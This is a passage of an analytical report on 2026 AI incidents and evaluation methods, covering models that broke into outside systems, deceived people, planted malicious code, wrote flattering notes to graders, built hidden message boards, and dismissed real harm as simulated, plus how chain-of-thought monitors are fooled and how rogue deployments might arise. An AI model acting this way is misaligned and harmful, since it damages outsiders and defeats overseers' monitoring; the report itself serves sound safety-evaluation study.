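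More testing of the same kind would probably not have helped much. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. If break-ins occurred at random at that rate, testers would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. But *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs at AISI. At that rate, 13 runs would give the same chance. The rate depended heavily on the situation, and Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution.

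Anthropic's ordinary tests detected a small but possibly important difference between two versions of Mythos 5. One version had practised on tasks that a genuine obstacle made impossible, and it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it for release. The company now thinks leaving out the practice was a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 worse.

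A lack of information about ability does not explain Anthropic's incidents well. The three incidents it described in July required only basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. METR (2026) had tested Mythos 5 before the model's release and found results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance in capability, although METR's tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit. Ability mattered more at OpenAI, where the agents combined several previously unknown software flaws to escape an environment that the company had tested and validated. AISI says it had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and did not reconsider quickly enough as newer models improved.

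Anthropic's decisive mistake was misjudging what its models could reach. If the models had been cut off from the internet, as intended, the same behaviour would have damaged only a simulation. But access doesn't explain why a model that can reach a stranger's computer breaks into it. AISI knew exactly what access it had given and still did not foresee that a model would use it to deceive people.

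The incidents partly support both views of AI risk. Nobody found a malicious goal behind them, and Soares had predicted that generally useful problem-solving habits could lead a model to bypass its restrictions without one. But a measure of general ability would not have shown that Mythos 5.1, the more capable model, is much less likely than Mythos 5 to do this.

### Repeating the behaviour in simulation

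Anthropic later built simulated versions of the incidents and ran them on eight released models. One was a hacking exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted targets. Another set of tests covered ordinary programming and data work that the model could not finish without probing or breaking the boundary of its test environment.

| Model | Runs with severe harm in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to cross the boundary |
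|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Severe harm here means that, within the simulation, the model faked an identity, deceived a person, planted something malicious or broke into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 had an unusually high rate of severe harm in the hacking exercise, and the rate fell sharply to about 30% in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But it was even lower in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, older models that had both been involved in real break-ins.

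The two columns also rank the models differently, which should worry anyone who relies on a single test. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary, yet it caused severe harm in a third of the hacking runs. Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary more often than any other model, but caused severe harm in the hacking runs only about a third as often as Mythos 5.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use. Another AI ran the simulations and tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users set an impossible task with unclear limits. Anthropic trusts the broad comparison between models more than the exact figures. The results are also harder to apply to ordinary use because models caused severe harm only after correctly concluding that something about the situation was fake.

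### When a model recognises a test

Researchers usually worry that a model will behave better when it detects that it is being watched. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made this argument in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him saying that AI systems can detect when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator appears to want. He also described a scenario in which AI goes from moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months. Developers would then have little time to discover that their tests were misleading.

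The 2026 incidents show that a model can behave worse when it believes it is being tested. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that the internet was simulated and published it. Tests will overstate the danger of such a model if it can tell tests from real life, but bad results are a fair warning if it often mistakes real life for a test.

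Suppose a model causes harm in a fraction $h_t$ of the cases it takes for a test and $h_r$ of those it takes for real, and that it takes a fraction $q$ of all cases for tests. Its overall rate of harm is then

$$h = q\,h_t + (1-q)\,h_r$$

In an invented example, a model causes harm 30% of the time when it believes it is in a simulation ($h_t$) and 1% of the time when it believes the situation is real ($h_r$). If it correctly recognises 90% of simulations, evaluators will measure a rate of about 27%. If it mistakes only 5% of real situations for simulations, its rate in real use will be about 2.5%, roughly an eleventh of the measured rate. But in a real situation so strange that the model mistakes it for a simulation 90% of the time, it will also cause harm about 27% of the time. Evaluators can measure the rate in simulations, but they rarely know how often a model will mistake a real situation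 for a test.

If a model behaves better in tests than in real use, its rate of harmful behaviour in tests, $h_t$, understates its rate in real use, $h_r$. Evaluators cannot tell from a single measured rate whether a model behaves better or worse in tests.

The available measurements don't show that models get steadily better at recognising tests as they become more capable. A pre-release version of Opus 4.5 remarked unprompted less often than Sonnet 4.5 that it might be in a test, although both could tell tests from real use when asked. In Anthropic's simulated incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that the situation was fake. These studies used different tests, so they can't establish a trend. Models may also recognise tests without mentioning it, so a more capable model could recognise more tests but mention fewer of them.

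This uncertainty makes it hard to interpret the better behaviour of newer models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether to credit improved training or awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic's replays of the real incidents, in which the model saw evidence from genuine systems, give some evidence for better training. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5.1 declined to continue about 85% of the time and Opus 5 did so every time, compared with about 23% for Mythos 5. However, Opus 5 almost always went ahead when given the internal model's transcript. The replays covered just one step at a time, and the newer models were continuing another model's work, which they may have found easier to criticise than their own.

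Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's stated excuse is that nothing is real. This is sensible, because Mythos 5 gave the same excuse while attacking real systems.

### When training hides the sign

Many developers monitor a model's chain of thought for signs of misconduct, since a model planning to cheat often writes its plan there. If training penalises the model for what it writes in its chain of thought, the model may learn to keep cheating without writing about it.

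In the 2025 paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and went on cheating, so counting only open admissions would have understated the problem. The researchers recommend against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

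Developers can also apply such pressure by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that several configuration errors caused a fraction of the company's training runs to train on models' chains of thought. The company does not say whether this changed the models' behaviour. In a different failure, a reward meant to encourage honesty taught Mythos Preview to pile up disclaimers and caveats. This strengthened an outward sign of honesty, which is as misleading as weakening a sign of misconduct.

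Tests can also miss misbehaviour when developers have trained the model on situations that resemble those tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic found that such training removed misbehaviour on the test but left much of it in other situations.

Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor when nobody has trained the model to hide anything. When Anthropic ran one of its automatic monitors over the record of Mythos 5's break-in, it flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's reasoning repeatedly stated that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But for the internal model, the monitor raised the alarm only because the model had noticed and described the harm it was doing. A developer who monitored only with the reasoning included, or only with it removed, would therefore have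 missed an incident.

### Faults that developers caught in time

Despite these problems, watching what models do has revealed faults early enough for developers to fix them. In February 2026, during the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The notes were aimed at pleasing whoever graded its work. The company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks responsible and resumed from an earlier version that had not learned the habit.

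In April, Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month to check them. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as being impossible or rewarding cheating, and put them back only after fixing them. To see what such faults can do, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. The model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's eight released models ever did. Because the researchers had concentrated the faulty tasks, this result doesn't show how many incidents the repairs prevented, but it is good evidence that the repairs were worth making.

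Biased reasoning has also become less common in Anthropic's newest models, apparently as a side effect of training changes that the company made before it was tracking the problem closely. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, Mythos 5 averaged about 4 in simulated tests, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both averaged less than 2. In a separate experiment, a partly trained version of Mythos 5 averaged about 2.8 after researchers gave it a broader set of alignment tasks than the released model had received. This supports the idea that training reduced the tendency itself, although the scores come from simulations and share their weaknesses. Anthropic designed the test only after the break-ins had already caused harm.

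OpenAI had a warning about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Their staff rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the security tests. By 8 July the agents had built another board.

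## What this means for evaluating AI systems

Examining an AI model closely takes weeks of expert work, so developers and governments need a rule for choosing which models to examine this way. The rule can be based on a model's general capability, its particular dangerous capabilities, or how it tends to behave.

### Screening by general capability

The simplest stand-in for general capability is the amount of computing used in training. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and developers of models with such capabilities have extra duties. California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold at $10^{26}$. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training begins, so no other rule gives an earlier warning.

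Computing power is only an input, though. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that would have needed $10^{26}$ operations would then need about $10^{25}$ two years later, and would fall outside the Californian rule with the same abilities. Small specialised systems, such as the genomic models that helped to design viruses, can fall below the threshold even without such improvements.

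Benchmarks measure ability more directly. Microsoft's 2025 safety policy uses tests of general reasoning, mathematics, planning and software engineering as leading indicators. If a model does well on them, Microsoft examines it more closely for dangerous capabilities.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the best. It lets a company treat a model as safe from catastrophic risk if the model meets three conditions:

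- It scores below a set mark on every general benchmark, with the marks placed under the best results of early 2024.
- It scores far below leading models and human experts on cheap tests of dangerous abilities.
- Nobody has specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If a model fails any of these conditions, the company must begin full testing. METR leaves the cutoff scores blank for each company to fill in, but supplies reference scores. On one test about laboratory protocols, for example, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and GPT-4o 57.4%.

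A general score rarely misses a dangerous chatbot. Specialised models are the main exception, and METR's condition about training data covers them. False alarms are common because many capable models pose no severe danger of any particular kind, but they matter less when an alarm leads only to more testing.

### Screening by dangerous capabilities or by behaviour

Tests for specific dangers raise fewer false alarms, because each threshold describes an ability that could lead to a particular harm, but they are worse at avoiding misses. Evaluators may fail to bring out an ability that a model has, or may never have thought to test for it. They also can't run the tests until a model exists, which is early enough to stop a release but may be too late to prevent harm inside the company that built it.

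Rules about behaviour mostly apply after the fact. Senate Bill 53 gives developers 15 days to report a model that deceives them to get round their controls or monitoring. This applies only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Because the rule excludes staged tests, it should raise few false alarms, but it will miss any model that deceives its developer successfully. It also depends on staff recognising what they have seen. OpenAI's team found the agents' message board about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but a duty to report would have helped only if someone had understood what the board meant.

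Behaviour is therefore a poor basis for choosing which models to examine, but it is much more useful during the examination, when evaluators can read records of a model's work and investigate anything odd.

### A cheap test before an expensive one

Companies and regulators can save money by using a cheap general score to decide which models get expensive specific tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator oversees 20 models, four of which could seriously help someone build a biological weapon. Fully examining one model costs $500,000 and delays its release by a month, which costs the developer and its customers another $4.5 million, for a total of $5 million. The general score runs from 0 to 100 and costs almost nothing.

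| Models that get a full examination | Number examined | Total cost | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 20 | $100 million | 0 |
| Those scoring 40 or more | 13 | $65 million | 0 |
| Those scoring 60 or more | 8 | $40 million | 1 |
| Those scoring 60 or more, or specially trained on biological data | 9 | $45 million | 0 |

The model missed by the cut-off of 60 is a specialised biology system that scores 45. If it has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $10 billion, missing it costs $100 million on average. Lowering the cut-off to 40 would catch it for an extra $25 million, which is worth paying if the chance of disaster is above 0.25%. Asking developers about their training data would catch it for only $5 million.

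Under the rule that includes training data, five of the nine models examined are harmless. Those false alarms cost $25 million, a quarter of the expected cost of the single miss. But if the disaster would cost only $100 million, each dangerous model would do $1 million of harm on average, and no full examination would be worth its cost.

A real regulator would not know that four models were dangerous, so it could not tell that it had missed one. Examining a few low-scoring models at random would give it some evidence. If it examined three of the twelve models that score below 60, it would have a 25% chance of finding the dangerous one.

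Full examinations also produce errors, which add to those of the initial screening test. With a cut-off of 60, screening by general score sends three of the four dangerous models, or 75%, to the full examination. If the full examination detects 80% of the dangerous models examined, the two stages together will detect only 60% of all dangerous models.

Screening by general score stops saving work as models improve. After a year or two, all 20 models might score above 60, and the regulator would again have to examine every one. The leading developers' models already score high enough to need a full examination. A small company can still use a general score to decide when to start worrying, but Anthropic and OpenAI would learn nothing new from it. Their harder problem is deciding what a full examination should contain.

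### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, considered ability, tendencies and safeguards together. It covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought. The companies also gave METR private information about how they used and monitored their agents.

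METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence much as a detective would:

- Means covered the harmful actions that agents were able to take.
- Motive covered whether they might attempt such actions.
- Opportunity covered whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

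METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, where progress was easy to check. On the MirrorCode benchmark, for example, they rebuilt complex programs without seeing the original code. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do.

When METR assessed agents' motives, it found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of an agent doing something extreme to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations and relied more on incidents from real work and from its own difficult tasks. It also considered what the companies' training rewarded.

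The evidence on opportunity was mixed. Monitoring varied in quality, and agents could in principle disable or fool it. But the best models still had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, which gave monitors a good chance of seeing a plan. The METR employee who defeated Anthropic's monitoring had made private notes while working out how to do it. Monitors able to read those notes, as they can read a model's reasoning, would have caught the employee almost immediately.

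METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They did not have the means to make one that could survive a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR's assessment is better than any single indicator could provide. The agents' programming skill alone would have suggested more danger than METR found, because the agents lacked stealth and strategy. Their habit of cheating on hard tasks would have been difficult to interpret without knowing what else they could do. Testing the model alone would not have measured monitoring, which depends on the company.

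### How Anthropic went from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. It revisited the risk that a model, acting on its own, makes a later catastrophe more likely, and listed eight ways this might happen, including poisoning the training data of future models and undermining decisions within major governments.

Anthropic divided misalignment into kinds. Some of it is known, because staff have seen it. Unknown misalignment could be pervasive, appearing in a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only under particular conditions. For each kind, the risk is

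$$\text{risk} = p \times h \times u$$

where $p$ is the chance that this kind of misalignment exists, $h$ is the catastrophic harm it would be expected to do, and $u$ is the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm | Share left unprevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since staff have seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
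| Unknown and context-dependent | Low (rated jointly with harm) | Low (rated jointly with chance) | Low |

As Mowshowitz points out, the formula is true by definition, so its result depends on the ratings put into it. Several of those ratings rely on Anthropic's claim that its models lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning that they can't deliberately evade its monitoring. In tests, the models were bad at reasoning without writing it down, at keeping things out of their chains of thought and at disguising their actions. If the models can't evade monitoring, Anthropic would probably have noticed a severe hidden fault by now, and it has not. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities were false.

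The argument that safeguards would prevent most of the harm depends on four steps: a misaligned model would make several attempts, some would happen where monitors were looking, the monitors would notice at least one, and staff would then stop the harm. If each step were 90% likely given the earlier ones, all four would hold only about 66% of the time. Mowshowitz doubts the third step, because Anthropic did not find the break-ins during its own tests until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. The argument assumes that this kind of failure will not happen, though monitoring of everyday work may not be as weak.

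The argument also depends on the claims that the eight routes cover the dangers well enough and that there is only a low risk of somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model. Mowshowitz disputes the first claim, arguing that Anthropic chose the routes and then prepared for them, so success against those eight is little evidence about a ninth.

Anthropic thought this argument probably still supported its earlier rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz argues that the overall risk can't be "very low" if the risk from deliberately built misalignment, which is one part of it, is "low". His own rating would be closer to "medium". He knows of no strict definition of these grades, so the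 change is better evidence that Anthropic had lost some confidence than that the danger had grown by any particular amount.

### Safety that rests on what models can't do

In October METR reviewed this part of the report and agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the review "relatively lightweight" and say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

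METR's template for smaller developers describes how to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Evaluators choose a task that any system with that ability could almost certainly do, then test whether the model can do it. They have to try as hard to get the model to succeed as a criminal who had stolen it might, which could mean retraining it, giving it better tools or having several copies work together. If the model still fails, it very likely lacks the dangerous ability.

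Arguing that a model is safe because it can't do serious damage is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the model's goals. A model that behaves well only because it is being watched is no more dangerous than a sincerely well-behaved one if neither could do serious damage.

The argument that a model is safe because it is unable to do harm holds only until models become capable enough. METR measures progress partly by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In METR's original study, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. If a dangerous act required a time horizon eight times as long as the best model's, models would need three doublings to reach it. That would take about 21 months at the original pace, or a year if the time horizon doubled every four months. METR's template therefore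 has companies repeat the full examination at least every six months, and whenever a new model's training uses at least four times as much effective compute as that of the last model examined.

When developers can no longer argue that a model is unable to do harm, they may also lose other evidence that it is safe. Anthropic can treat a clean record as a sign of good character because it claims that its models can't hide their behaviour, which is itself an argument from inability. A model that learned to evade monitoring would weaken both the case that it couldn't do harm and the case that it didn't want to, possibly at the same time.

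Anthropic says one limitation of its report is that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Mowshowitz expects such changes. A model that understands that a tactic would fail has no reason to try it, so it might show no sign of the tactic until it would work. If he is right, the absence of attempts will be least informative when developers most need evidence of safety. Safeguards and alignment training also need constant improvement, but they at least have a chance of working on a model that could do serious damage.

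### When the tests are too easy

To argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, evaluators need a task that it fails, and such tasks are running out. In June 2026, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not find the upper limit of its abilities. METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model occasionally misread subtle instructions and chose poorly which results to pursue in an open-ended task. These are reasonable grounds, but they depend much more on qualitative judgement than on test scores.

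Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. Item response theory shows how quickly such a test loses its value. If a model has a chance $P$ of answering a question correctly, the amount that the question reveals about the model's ability is proportional to

$$P(1-P)$$

Under the Rasch model, a standard model of test scores, the information a question provides about an AI system's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the system answers correctly. This is 0.25 when the system is right half the time and about 0.02 when it is right 98% of the time, so evaluators would need roughly 13 times as many of the easy questions to measure ability equally well.

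By August, Anthropic was saying that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", Axios reports. It had started using a harder test called CoBench, in which a model has to find the root cause of problems that arose inside Anthropic and have since been solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could already diagnose reliably. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff.

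On Anthropic's index of general capability, Model 2 was only about a month of progress ahead of Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that the index underrates Model 2, because Anthropic may not have bothered to give an internal tool a full range of general skills. Model 2 seems to have improved most at the work Anthropic needed done. CoBench is a single test, but the gap between its results and the index suggests that a general score can miss progress towards automated AI research.

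Even experts with a great deal of private information can disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the point at which AI's own contribution doubles the pace of AI progress, and the company thought it had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

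OpenAI reached a similar point with hacking. In August it slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyberattack capability, although it had not shown that Astra had done so.

Caution was the right response. But a threshold is useful because it separates models that need special treatment from models that don't, and it can't do that once no test can show that a leading model falls below the threshold. Developers then need another way to decide how careful to be.

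### Examining companies as well as models

One response is to write harder tests, and METR said after testing Mythos 5 that it would need more of them. But evaluators increasingly want other kinds of evidence. METR argues for assessing whole companies at regular intervals instead of individual models at release. For example, Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily for coding, for work with agents and for generating data, but the company has no plans to release it, so rules that apply only when a model goes on sale would not cover it.

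Anthropic now reviews models before its own staff use them widely. At first, it allowed Model 2 only in parts of the company with better controls. Mowshowitz welcomes this, but notes that the review was short and had to rely mostly on tests of earlier versions of the model.

METR's template would start evaluation even earlier, before a company trained a larger version of its leading model. The company would predict the new model's abilities from how test scores had risen with computing power. It would then have to persuade an outside body that training would not take the model past a danger threshold before the right safeguards were ready. This addresses the timing problem, but predictions from past trends are least reliable if abilities change suddenly.

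In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argues that it is premature to talk about outsiders verifying companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to confirm or refute and no company makes public claims covering all the important questions about losing control of AI. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about what might go wrong and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Other developers could then copy safety methods that work, and independent scientists, who would profit less from rapid progress, could argue for a different balance between safety and speed. Readers could also judge whether the investigators did a good job. METR tried to follow this approach in its report on the Hugging Face attack, although it did not publish its code or the prompts it gave the AI models that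 helped with the analysis.

### Cost, secrecy and independence

Tests become more expensive as models improve, because evaluators often need people to attempt the same, increasingly long tasks for comparison. If three experts each attempt 50 tasks at $100 an hour, the total is $120,000 when each task takes eight hours, and $2.4 million when each takes about a month of full-time work, or 160 hours. Results from the month-long tasks may also be out of date by the time they are ready. Investigations inside companies need even more skilled labour, and few people can do them. This is a good reason to use cheap screening for smaller developers, so that the available experts can concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Given how much those companies spend on training, the expense is a weaker reason to exempt them from thorough evaluation.

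Secrecy is harder to deal with. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR received extensive private data from Anthropic about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate concern, particularly for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast. But much of the hidden evidence could support more than one interpretation, so readers had to trust METR's judgement on the questions where they would most want to check it. METR published a table describing which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

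Cotra's call for openness meets the most resistance on automated AI research, where ordinary tests are already failing, because the details that would help outsiders judge the risk would often help competitors too.

Evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or remove any part of it, though it did neither and METR changed none of its conclusions. The terms for the Frontier Risk Report were better because no company could block publication, but any of the four could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. One reader commented beneath METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR acknowledges that these relationships affected its reporting. It sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very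 relevant to its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Companies can also choose not to request an outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the power to request one for the August report but had not done so when the report came out.

Cotra believes that the industry will eventually need shared technical standards, enforced equally across companies and countries. Compulsory assessment would at least prevent companies from quietly withdrawing, and evaluators would no longer need to stay on good terms with a company to get access. It would not settle how much evaluators could publish. A regulator could let several competing teams examine the same confidential evidence and report separately. The public could then see how much the conclusions depended on one team's judgement without seeing the evidence itself.
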